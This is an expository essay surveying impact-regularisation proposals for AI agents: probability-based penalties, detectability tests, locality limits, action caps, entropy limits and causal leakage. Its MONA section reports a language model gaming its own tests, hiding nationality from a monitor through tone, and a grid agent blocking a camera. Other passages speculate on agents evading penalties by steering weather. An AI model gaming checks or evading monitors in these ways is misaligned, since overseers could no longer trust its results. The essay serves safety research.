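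The doubling time is an assumption, and errors in the real atmosphere don't grow at one steady rate. Forecasts also fail much sooner than 106 days, because forecasters start with far more uncertainty than the width of an atom. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody can predict the weather more than about 10 days ahead. At the illustrative rate, an error of about 30 kilometres grows to 1,000 kilometres in ten days, and making the initial error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only 20 days.

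One way to measure impact is to add up how far each particle ends up from where it would have been had the agent done nothing. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, so if each is displaced by 1,000 kilometres, the total is about 10⁵⁰ metres. Pressing a key eventually causes about as much displacement as deliberately setting off a hurricane. Carrying every person on Earth 1,000 kilometres from home would add less than a millionth of that total.

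Yudkowsky calls the resulting failure chaotic permissiveness. If the agent will rearrange all the air in the atmosphere whatever it does, the penalty doesn't discourage it from choosing an arrangement that serves its goals, perhaps by steering a hurricane towards some region or destroying a target with lightning.

Leaving out the atmosphere and measuring only large, solid objects doesn't solve the problem either. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises its actions have left the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would be a trivial impact compared with displacing that much mass. The problem arises even though the AI can estimate the change in the orbits, because the measure counts only the amount of matter displaced, and people are a very small part of the matter in the solar system.

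### Judging the effect in advance

Armstrong and Levinstein start by asking what one could have predicted before the AI acted. In their example, the AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast had an enormous effect, but they argue that it shouldn't count as high impact, because any number of other small things could have swung such a close election. Before breakfast, the AI would have given Alice about the same chance of winning whichever food it served.

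The penalty should compare probabilities, and its size depends heavily on the order of the calculation. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of two coasts, with equal probability, and the AI's action will switch it to the other coast. The AI doesn't know which coast would have been hit. If it compares the futures with and without its action case by case and then averages the differences, the hurricane is always in a different place, so the impact is as large as it can be. If it first works out the probabilities for each future and then compares them, each coast has a 50% chance of being hit in both, so the impact is zero. Yudkowsky's particle formula measures distance before averaging, so chaos drives it to its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein average first and then measure distance.

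An action can determine an outcome while barely changing its predicted probability. In a toy model with 101 switches, a hurricane forms exactly when an odd number of them are on. The AI controls one switch and is 90% sure how each of the other 100 is set, independently of the rest. Flipping its switch always causes or prevents a hurricane, but changes the probability the AI assigns to one by only 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. This is because its small doubts about the other switches combine to leave it almost completely unsure whether an odd or even number of them are on.

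This also weakens the worry that a more capable AI will foresee everything and stop acting. AI Impacts argues that chaos limits prediction for any intelligence, since some uncertainty about the starting state always remains. It gives the example of pinball, where neither a person nor an AI can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times first. Parts of the brain also seem to be chaotic, with small uncertainties growing substantially in less than a second, so even a very good model might be unable to predict the capricious voter. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the AI's ignorance an advantage because it helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. An AI that plans to put Alice in office must expect its plan to raise her chances, and the penalty will reflect this.

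But not every effect passes through that much noise. Suppose someone asks the AI whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. The AI knows that it will, and foresees that saying so will complete a proof that engineers need for a new source of energy. Answering will change the world, and so will refusing if its makers respond by building a different AI. Armstrong and Levinstein admit a similar difficulty. News that their AI had done anything at all might spread and influence economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research. If the AI could predict some of this, there might be no penalty weight at which it acts and still has a low impact.

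Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse the world with the agent's knowledge of it. Would it be acceptable for an AI to release a poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt?

Whether impact can be measured depends on which variables the penalty covers. Take a town of 10,000 people where about 1% die in a normal year, and suppose the poison raises each person's risk by just one percentage point, to 2%. The expected number of deaths rises from 100 to 200, and the probability of more than 150 deaths goes from almost 0 to almost 1. The death toll is therefore predictable even though nobody can predict who will die. AI Impacts makes the same distinction for weather, where averages remain predictable after individual storms no longer are, though it adds that in some chaotic systems even the averages may be unpredictable.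 So a penalty on foreseeable effects can still count the poisoning, provided that somebody has included deaths among the variables.

People can't cause butterfly effects on purpose, but a capable AI might, and it could hide its influence from a penalty that ignored everything passing through the weather. Comparing probabilities avoids that blanket exemption, since the AI can foresee any effect it can aim. AI Impacts also notes that controlling the weather would mean adjusting the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew, so there would be more than one chance to detect the AI's influence. Still, intuitions about these cases are not very reliable. Daniel Filan, who collected such puzzles in *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, thought it probable that he had misjudged at least one of them or that at least one made no sense.

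### Twenty billion questions

The next step is to choose what to assign probabilities to. Complete descriptions of the world won't work, because each one either includes the running AI or doesn't, and so has probability 0 given either X (the AI's start signal gets through) or ¬X (it doesn't). Every world possible given X would then count as completely different from every world possible given ¬X.

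Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is *coarse-graining*, which means treating worlds as equal when they agree on a chosen list of variables. They call the method "twenty billion questions", after the guessing game. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For a world w, the list of all these values is written V_w, and two worlds v and w belong to the same cell if

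V_v = V_w

Continuous quantities such as air pressure have to be divided into ranges first. The penalty is then the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any cell:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The AI only has to estimate how likely the values of the billions of variables are, so nobody has to measure them. The definitions don't have to be perfect either. The stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire, even though the wire would carry noise or nothing in a world without a stock exchange. However, the variables mustn't be too closely tied to X. The AI's own electricity consumption would immediately reveal X, but the whole county's consumption might be fine if the AI's share is too small to stand out from the usual variation.

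The variables used to measure impact don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein want a list so long and varied that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing something on it. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so they intend the penalty to apply before the AI gains that much control. Each new variable should make the penalty harder to evade, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

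I think the formula as written works against this aim. Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each with an even chance of being yes. They define about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to be yes, half the cells double in probability and the other half drop to zero, but no cell's probability changes by more than about one in a billion. So R is about 0.000000001, even though the AI completely controls one of the variables. With a billion variables, the score would be even smaller. The formula gives a high score if the AI concentrates probability in one or a few cells, but it can miss a drastic change that leaves the other variables as uncertain as before.

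Adding the differences over all the cells, instead of taking the largest, brings back saturation. If the AI shifts each of a billion independent, bell-curve variables by one ten-thousandth of its usual spread, nobody would notice any single shift. But together the shifts make the two sets of worlds almost completely distinguishable, and the summed difference (halved, so that it runs from 0 to 1) is about 0.89.

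Naiff and Goel restate the idea with a separate number for each feature of the world. One penalty they suggest is the expected value of the largest difference in any feature between the actual state and the baseline state:

E[‖Φ(s) − Φᵇ‖∞]

Here Φ(s) is the list of features in the state s, Φᵇ is the same list for the baseline, and the ∞ sign means only the largest difference counts. A large change in Shanghai now registers no matter how many other features are on the list. But like the particle measure, this formula takes the difference before the average, so two equally unpredictable stock markets will look different even if the AI has had no foreseeable effect on either. The features also need a common scale, since a change of 10 in air pressure isn't comparable to a change of 10 in a stock index.

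A better version might compute each variable's probabilities separately, with and without the AI, and take the largest difference. This would detect the forced variable without being affected by the billion tiny shifts. Unless the list also included combinations of variables, it would miss changes in how variables are correlated, such as two power stations that used to fail independently now always failing on the same day.

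The choice of variables remains the hardest part. Io's rotation speed will stay the same through almost any disaster on Earth, so adding a thousand variables like it gives little protection. The Shanghai stock exchange is much more sensitive, but it may also react to the AI's harmless successes. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that using a wide variety of variables can make up for not knowing in advance which ones matter, but nobody can check whether it does for every plan a capable AI might think of.

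### Would the AI build a machine to control the weather?

Yudkowsky's main objection is that such penalties can reward enormous interventions to keep the world at its baseline. He imagines an AI that builds a weather-control system so that at least its later actions won't disturb the weather, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything as close as possible to its expected course. Giving some variables more weight than others doesn't remove the incentive.

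One reply is that the AI can always choose to do nothing. Suppose its active goal u can never be worth more than 1 point and doing nothing has no penalty. The AI will then reject any plan with a weighted penalty above 1, so it won't build the weather machine if the penalty for building it is reliably higher than that. This holds however much disturbance the machine would cancel, because the AI can avoid the whole penalty by doing nothing.

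For this to work, the penalty has to register the machine itself. An average over a billion variables might hardly notice it if most of them stayed normal, which is a reason for using the largest difference. The same applies over time. If the AI could take over the world on Monday and have everything back in place by Friday, a penalty that looked only at Friday would miss it. The penalty should therefore use the largest difference at any moment, so that later repairs earn no refund. (Taken literally, this would also count differences a hundred million years from now, when the effects of any useful AI may be huge, so distant times would need less weight.)

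In Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-graining formula, R can't exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities. The penalty weight μ therefore has to be large enough that the penalty for even a partly detected takeover exceeds the gain. If a takeover changes the largest probability by only 0.01, μ has to be above 100 to outweigh a gain of 1 point.

The other reply is that the AI has little reason to cancel its chaotic effects. If the penalty compares probabilities, an unpredictable change in next year's storms adds almost nothing to it, and a project to control those storms would make the future less like the baseline, in which they are also unpredictable.

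These replies seem to answer the objection for ordinary weather, but they don't answer it when the AI foresees a specific large effect whatever it does, as with the question about the computer program. Even doing nothing then incurs a penalty, and the AI might find that a huge effort to restore the expected course of events scores best. If silence really is harmless, the AI will stay silent whenever a useful answer would have foreseeable consequences, which is safer but leaves it little to do.

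### How much does it matter that the AI ran?

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how informative it is to learn that an AI has started. If the AI is about to take over the world, whether it started is the most important fact about the future, and the name of the next president hardly matters. If the AI has a low impact, learning that it started should be no more informative than learning some other fact.

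To turn this into a number, they take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores outcomes from a different point of view, and a large set ℱ of facts that could be true with or without the AI. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where the maximum is over every utility function u′ in 𝒰 and every collection of facts S drawn from ℱ. The AI asks how much better or worse the future would look, from the most affected point of view, if someone who already knew S also learned that the AI had started.

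One advantage of this method over coarse-graining is that it gives weight to what might matter. Planetary orbits a billion years from now would count for little if none of the utility functions depended on them. But someone has to choose 𝒰. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI or another superintelligence select functions that are likely to include what people really value, then adding others as a precaution. They would exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI started. So the method needs at least a rough idea of human values and relies on a powerful AI to provide it. The functions also need a common scale, since multiplying one by a thousand would multiply its differences by the same amount.

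Taking the maximum over collections of facts can make even making breakfast count as high impact. Suppose S contains the facts that the election is tied except for one voter, and that this voter will choose Alice if she eats apricots and Bob if she eats biscuits. Given S, whether the AI makes breakfast decides the election. The AI doesn't know these facts, but the formula uses whichever collection makes X matter most. To avoid this, ℱ would have to exclude such revealing facts, or the AI would have to use only what it knows.

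Naiff and Goel's simplified version considers one fact at a time. This helps only if no single fact contains as much information as the whole collection, and a single fact can contain a great deal if it joins many statements with "and".

### Would the future contain evidence of it?

Armstrong and Levinstein take another approach and ask whether an observer with information about the future could tell that the AI had run. They apply the same test to someone who might have lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today could tell from all the available evidence whether that person existed, the person's impact was presumably very low.

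They imagine taking a slice through the AI's future light cone, perhaps 50 years after it starts. The AI has an ordinary, limited ability to estimate probabilities, which they call P′, and it uses this to guess what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, P, would conclude from the slice. Ideally, P would find every event g in the slice equally likely with and without the AI, given the background information b:

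E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|) = 0

But an ideal reasoner with all the data could probably always detect the AI, because some atoms would be out of place. So they ask how much of the data it would need. They take a random sample containing a fraction ρ of the slice, written g^ρ, and look for the smallest ρ at which either of these is true:

E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10

E′[P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) / P(g^ρ | X, b)] > 10

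The reasoner would then expect the sample to be more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, as they acknowledge. An AI that has transformed the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to detect it. An AI that has made a few paperclips may go undetected until the sample covers almost the whole slice.

This avoids saturation because being detectable in principle no longer counts as high impact. However, Armstrong and Levinstein set R equal to ρ, which makes the penalty larger for an AI that is *harder* to detect. An AI maximising u − μR would then have a reason to leave as many traces as possible. Setting R to 1 − ρ would correct this.

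Very large ratios can also cause trouble, even when they are unlikely. Suppose the sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a bizarre trace that is a billion times more likely if the AI ran. That possibility alone adds 1,000 to the expected ratio and sets off the detector. Yudkowsky warns against penalties with a denominator that can get close to zero, because the agent may spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. He says a penalty mustn't grow faster than its probability shrinks. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would reduce the problem, though a denominator of exactly zero would still give infinity.

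Detectability is also a poor substitute for importance. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a devastating pandemic in the next 50 years without the AI, and the AI makes one certain. The AI has made the pandemic only five times as likely, so a pandemic alone wouldn't reach the threshold. Yet a harmless AI that carved its name on a million rocks would be easy to detect. Yudkowsky also notes that it is hard to see why people would want the AI's work to go unnoticed. People who asked for pink cars, for example, presumably want someone to see them.

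### Comparing the shape of the future

Armstrong and Levinstein's last proposal compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions, such as their averages, spread and number of peaks. It is meant to work without a list of variables, utility functions or traces. Without a powerful AI, the future could go in many directions. An AI that pursues a goal without restraint would push the future towards a few outcomes, so the distribution should become narrower and more sharply peaked.

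The measure still requires a definition of how close two worlds are, and Armstrong and Levinstein want the shapes to match under many different definitions. They admit that the AI might find a future that passes the comparison and still serves its goal at everyone else's expense. For example, a future in which Alice and Bob are equally likely to win the election has the same two-peaked shape as one in which the AI is equally likely to rule from London or Tokyo.

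A more standard way to compare probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. Here it would average the logarithm of

P(w | ¬X) / P(w | X)

over the worlds w that might occur without the AI. But in all those worlds the AI is off, so their probability given X is zero and the divergence is infinite. An AI that made one paperclip would get the same infinite score as one that took over the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking at divergences that have an upper limit, including some members of a family called Bregman divergences, but leave open whether any of them would work. An upper limit alone isn't enough. If a bounded measure still compares complete worlds that never overlap, it may give every action its maximum score, which is saturation again with a finite number in place of infinity.

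## Can an agent's effects be confined to one place and one stretch of time?

Instead of comparing whole futures, designers could let an agent change things in one garage until five o'clock and require it to leave everything else as it would have been. This could mean limiting the agent's task (paint this one car), what it optimises (only results before five o'clock affect its score), what it reasons about (it has a model of the garage and nothing else), or what it affects. Only the last is a limit on the agent's causal footprint, and the other three don't guarantee it.

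Suppose the agent's score depends only on how pink the car is at five o'clock today. It releases one of the self-copying painting machines from Arbital's example, and the car is pink by four. If the machines double in number every day, there are about a billion of them after 30 days. The agent has no reason to prevent this, because nothing that happens after five o'clock changes its score. A small task, optimised for a single day, could therefore have effects that last for years. Restricting the agent's reasoning to the garage would make this worse, because it couldn't foresee the machines getting out. Conversely, a thermostat that keeps one room at 20 degrees forever has an endless task, but its effects hardly leave the building.

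### Small tasks and plans that people can abort

Yudkowsky recommends giving an AI tasks with limits on space, time, and the knowledge and effort they require. For the cauldron, this means specifying how long it has to stay full and treating a 99.9% chance that it is full as no worse than a 99.99% chance. The robot then has no reason to add another bucket. He applies the same idea to each step of the AI's reasoning. It should accept an adequate solution instead of looking for the best one, for example by considering only ten options or stopping its search after five minutes.

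He would also divide long jobs into short stages and perhaps use a separate copy of the AI for each, with no copy looking beyond the end of its own stage. This requires a compact description of what a finished stage looks like, such as "the car is sanded and dry". It also allows one stage to cause harm in a later one. The copy that sands the car has no incentive to avoid leaving dust that will catch fire when the next copy switches on a heater.

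People may need to stop even a short plan halfway. *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes shutting down an AI from aborting its plan. If people switch off an AI that has already released painting machines, the machines carry on. A plan is abortable if people can easily switch it to having very little net impact. In this example, the AI would build the machines so that an abort signal makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves with as little further action from the AI as possible.

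A designer could test for this by predicting how the world would look if someone aborted the plan at noon, and comparing that with a world in which the plan never began. The prediction would have to be very reliable. If a billion machines receive the abort signal and one in a million fails to stop, 1,000 machines keep running, and one is enough to start the process again. Aborting also can't reverse what has already happened, so cars that are pink at noon would stay pink.

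### Avoiding distant effects means thinking about them

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposes a broader principle of locality, under which an AI should avoid affecting, reasoning about or optimising anything outside a local chunk of spacetime (a limited region over a limited period). The chunk should exclude the user, other people, other capable AI systems and the hardware the AI runs on. For example, an AI designing a bolt would work on the bolt without reasoning about or trying to influence the engineer's opinion of it or the AI's own power supply.

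Wentworth points out that these demands conflict in any reasonably complex case. To avoid polluting the river behind the garage, the agent has to know where the drain leads and what paint thinner does to fish. An agent that can't think about the river will avoid polluting it only by luck, but being able to think about the river also gives the agent the knowledge it would need to affect the river on purpose.

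Wentworth proposes choosing problems in which the demands don't conflict, and having the system stop with an informative error when they do. For example, an agent in a garage with a drain would report that it can't tell where its waste will go. He accepts that such a system probably wouldn't do anything useful at first, but he thinks the errors would gradually make its designers less confused. He intends his principles for people designing a system, and warns that some would be dangerous as goals for the system itself.

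Yudkowsky suggests dividing the work instead. One component searches for a way to paint the car today. A separate component then answers one yes-or-no question about the plan, such as whether it will have effects over the next year. The planner never uses the answer to choose or improve a plan. The second component can safely have more information about rivers and predict further ahead than the planner because it doesn't propose anything.

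But operators might undo this separation by asking for another plan each time the answer is yes. Suppose the questioner misses 1% of plans with harmful distant effects, its mistakes are independent, and every plan it sees is harmful. The chance that at least one of 100 plans gets through is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The operators would be optimising against the questioner even though the planner isn't. Wentworth has a similar concern that designers who keep adjusting a system until the errors stop may select one whose failures are harder to see. Operators should therefore investigate after a yes before they ask for anything else.

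### How far does a change spread?

The questioner also needs a way to measure distant effects. It could predict the world twice, once with the action and once with the null action, and record the difference for each region x and time t:

D(x, t) = |state of x at t with the action − state of x at t without it|

This record is a profile of the footprint in space and time. Its *radius* at time t is the greatest distance from the action at which D is above some small threshold ε (epsilon). Its *duration* is the time until D falls below ε everywhere and stays there. Its *decay* is how quickly D shrinks with distance or time. The threshold is necessary because every act slightly disturbs its whole light cone. A designer could require, for example, that D not exceed ε anywhere more than 100 metres from the action, or at any time more than 24 hours after it.

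Physicists make the same comparison in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. In *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata* (1992), Bagnoli, Rechtman and Ruffo compare two copies of a row that start out differing in a single cell. They call the difference damage, whether or not it harms anything. This damage can disappear, stay where it is or spread.

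Under rule 232, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. If the agent's action changes one cell to 1 in a long row of 0s, the majority is still 0 for that cell and for each of its neighbours, so the row is all 0s again after one step. The action has a radius of 0 and a duration of one step.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. Now the single 1 produces a 1 on either side of its old position. At the next step those produce 1s two cells out, while their effects on the middle cell cancel. As *Modelling reliability of reversible circuits with 2D second-order cellular automata* (2023) explains, the edge of the damage moves one cell per step in both directions, and the number of differing cells after n steps is

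2^(number of 1s in n written in binary)

Three is 11 in binary, so four cells differ after three steps. Four is 100, so two cells differ after four. Changing one neighbour always changes the result under rule 90, so the damage spreads in the same way whatever row it starts in. The majority rule is less consistent:

| Rule and starting row | Differing cells after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Radius | Duration |
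|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 0s | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | One step |
| Majority, last 0 before a long block of 1s | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Permanent |
| Majority, alternating 0s and 1s | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Grows by one cell per step | Permanent |
| Rule 90, any row | 2, 2, 4, 2 | Grows by one cell per step | Permanent |

In the second row of the table, the action moves the border between the 0s and the 1s by one cell, and the border never moves back. In the third, it creates a small block of identical cells that keeps growing, while the undisturbed row goes on alternating. The same action under the same rule can vanish, leave a permanent mark or spread without limit, depending on where the agent acts, so testing it in one place doesn't show how far its effects will reach elsewhere. Background noise may also erase a mark that looked permanent. Bagnoli and colleagues found that under the majority rule, swapping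 a few randomly chosen pairs of cells at each step makes the borders wander and merge until the whole row is uniform.

Rule 90 also shows why an impact measure has to record the radius separately from the number of changes. After 1,023 steps, 1,024 cells differ. One step later, only two do, but each is 1,024 cells from where the agent acted. A penalty based on the number of differing cells would fall by more than 99% in that one step, even though the radius had grown by one cell.

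Physicists often summarise the spread with a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a tiny disturbance multiplies. For cellular automata, Bagnoli and colleagues calculate it by following each damaged cell as if the others weren't there, so changes never cancel. Under rule 90, the number of paths the damage can take doubles every step and reaches 1,024 after ten steps, when only four cells differ. The exponent is useful for telling a stable rule from an unstable one, but it greatly exaggerates this footprint. *Introducing Lyapunov profiles of cellular automata* (2015) criticises adding up the damage and discarding the record for each cell, because that record shows how the damage travels in each direction. An impact measure would have to use that record to detect whether the damage is heading for the river.

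When the world contains chance events, designers have to decide how to match the world with the action to the world without it. *Cellular Automata* replays the rule from a different starting row with the same random events, so any difference comes from the starting row. *On Damage Spreading Transitions* notes that the problem isn't fully specified until the model defines how randomness enters. As with the hurricane and the two coasts, comparing the two worlds case by case and comparing probabilities can give opposite answers. Suppose every cell in a rule 90 row starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent flips one of them. If the runs with and without the flip share all other starting values, the damage spreads forever. But each cell has a 50% chance of being 1 at every step in both runs, so a profile that compares probabilities cell by cell shows no footprint.

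A fixed boundary can count the task itself as a violation. Suppose an agent is asked to paint a car pink in its owner's garage. The owner drives the car out at six o'clock, and it is still pink ten years later in another city. Designers could exempt the car, but they would have to decide whether the exemption covers an accident caused by another driver staring at the car.

### Optimising only the next step

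Designers can instead leave the agent's effects unmeasured and limit how far ahead it plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, with an early action setting up a later payoff. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns such plans because training gives its early actions credit for later rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. At each step the agent maximises only

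rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the future. So the agent can still take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks it is a good step. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both results held over ten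 training runs.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Ordinary training still produced scores above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Changing only the applicant's nationality sharply lowered this model's score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change made little difference.

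The third test, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step deducts 0.01. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. This raises its score because the second box earns 1 point, while even ten extra steps would lose only 0.1. The MONA agent, with a horizon of one step, didn't learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common, though they also helped the agent complete the task when the approval was unreliable. MONA training also stopped an agent that had always blocked the camera from doing so. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the difference between MONA and ordinary training using the public code.

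The approval has to be independent of outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. A longer horizon doesn't always help. In one small decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent looking one step ahead collects 91 points, while one looking two steps ahead loses 91.

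Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. This removes one reason for the agent to cause distant effects, but doesn't limit the effects themselves. If the overseer approves releasing a painting machine without realising that it copies itself, the MONA agent will release it. The researchers say the method can't prevent hacks that take only one step, so each step must be too small to do unacceptable damage. Choosing that size requires some estimate of how far a single action's effects can spread, which the space-time profile was meant to provide. The researchers also expect MONA to reduce performance, since an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good, and in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time.

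### Counting actions or heat

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, doubts that anyone can observe the state of the open world well enough to use existing impact measures against catastrophes. But an agent can always observe its own actions, so he proposes a legal limit on how many it may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators may allow sequences of T actions if there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very safe. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit they want and their evidence from shorter sequences. They could count only actions with tangible outside effects, such as calls to other software, and not each word the agent generates while thinking.

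The cap needs neither a do-nothing baseline nor a model of the world, which makes it much easier to enforce than a limit on measured spread. But the step from T − 1 to T relies on the assumption that one more action makes little difference. A safe with an eight-digit code is a counterexample, because every sequence of seven key presses leaves it shut, and no amount of evidence about those sequences shows what an eighth press will do. The evidence is also hard to collect, since 100 permitted actions give 10²⁰ sequences of length ten, and regulators would have to judge from a tiny sample.

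The number of actions also can't tell us how long their effects will last. Writing a program and starting it takes two actions, but the program may then run for years. Osogami acknowledges that the length of a sequence of actions isn't a direct proxy for risk, and would exclude any action that could be catastrophic by itself. For several agents working together, he would count all their actions in one graph, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. A cap on actions seems most useful for guaranteeing that a person regularly checks what the agent is doing, but it can't replace predicting the effects of the last permitted action.

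Another proposal limits entropy production, which is roughly the rate at which usable energy turns into waste heat, divided by temperature. The agent must keep the predicted rate in its local region within some margin δ (delta) of what it would be if the agent did nothing:

|σ(action) − σ(no action)| ≤ δ

where σ (sigma) is the entropy produced per second. The idea comes from discussions of Yudkowsky's strawberry problem: how could people get an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without causing anything disruptive? The hope is that useful work needs far less entropy production than a catastrophe does. Supporters add that the agent would need only a reasonable estimate of the total, so it wouldn't have to predict every gust of wind.

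The painting machines could exceed such a cap. A billion of them using a milliwatt each would give off a megawatt of heat, which would count if the region included wherever they ended up. But many terrible acts need hardly any energy. A kettle uses about 2,000 watts, so at room temperature it produces entropy at a rate of nearly 7 watts per kelvin. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts, or a third of a watt per kelvin, and their death removes that contribution. A margin wide enough for the agent to boil one kettle would therefore also allow it to kill about 20 people.

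## How can influence that leaks beyond the intended causes be detected?

Designers can list the variables an agent may change and check whether its influence also reaches any others, which is *causal leakage*. This test relies on cause and effect because distance is a poor guide to which effects a designer wanted. For example, an agent that paints a car may fill the garage with fumes that make the owner ill, while its message that the car is ready is supposed to reach her even in another city.

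This requires a causal graph with a node for each variable, an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. In the garage, one arrow might run from the agent's choice of cleaning method to the paint thinner in the drain, and another from the drain to the fish in the river. The graph helps predict the effects of an *intervention*, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability distribution of Y when someone sets X to x, regardless of what would normally determine X. The intervention removes every arrow that points into X and leaves those that start at X in place.

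Let a be the agent's action, Ø the null action, and Y a variable outside the permitted list. The leakage into Y is the difference between

P(Y | do(a)) and P(Y | do(Ø))

### Why correlation misleads

Watching what else changes when the agent acts is easier than intervening on its actions, but it can suggest leakage where there is none. Suppose half of all days are hot. The agent runs the garage fan on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones, and algae bloom in the river on 30% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. The fan does not affect the river, but algae bloom on 28% of the days when it runs and only 12% of the others, because heat drives both. If someone forces the fan on or off regardless of the weather, the bloom rate is 20% either way, so the leakage is zero.

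*Mutual information* has the same fault. It measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The fan and the algae share about 0.03 bits, even though neither influences the other.

Comparing hot days only with hot days, and cool days only with cool days, removes this error but allows another. Suppose a pump runs exactly when a sensor shows high water, which happens on half of all days, and floods the neighbour's cellar each time. The sensor reading already reveals whether the pump is running, so the mutual information between the pump and the cellar, given the reading, is zero. The same is true of any agent whose inputs completely determine its actions, however much damage those actions do.

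Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, propose a measure that handles both cases. They treat an arrow as a wire carrying a signal from X to Y. They cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values of X, drawn in their usual proportions but independently of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original system and the one with the cut wire. If Z stands for the other causes of Y, it equals

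Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the outcome with the wire intact, and the bottom is its probability with random input. For the pump these are 1 and ½, so the arrow's strength is 1 bit. For the fan they are equal, so the strength is 0. Janzing and colleagues compare the cut to a vaccine trial in which older people request the vaccine more often, but it also fails more often for them. Cutting the arrow means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for one.

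Measuring the strength of a causal arrow also detects some influence that leakage, the difference between P(Y | do(a)) and P(Y | do(Ø)), misses. Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. The agent controls one switch, and the other is up half the time. The lamp is on with probability ½ whatever the agent does, so the leakage is zero. Yet the arrow from the agent's switch to the lamp has a strength of 1 bit. If the agent can see the other switch, both probabilities in the definition of leakage should be conditional on what it sees.

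But arrow strength can't replace the comparison with doing nothing. An agent that opens a floodgate every day scores 0 bits, because shuffling its actions between days changes nothing. An agent that opens the gate on one day in 1,000 and floods the valley each time scores only about 0.011 bits. Janzing and colleagues discuss an alternative, channel capacity, which measures the strongest dependence that any pattern of inputs could produce. It would be 1 bit for the floodgate. They prefer to measure the influence a variable actually has, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. For a safety measure, the influence the agent could have through the gate probably matters more.

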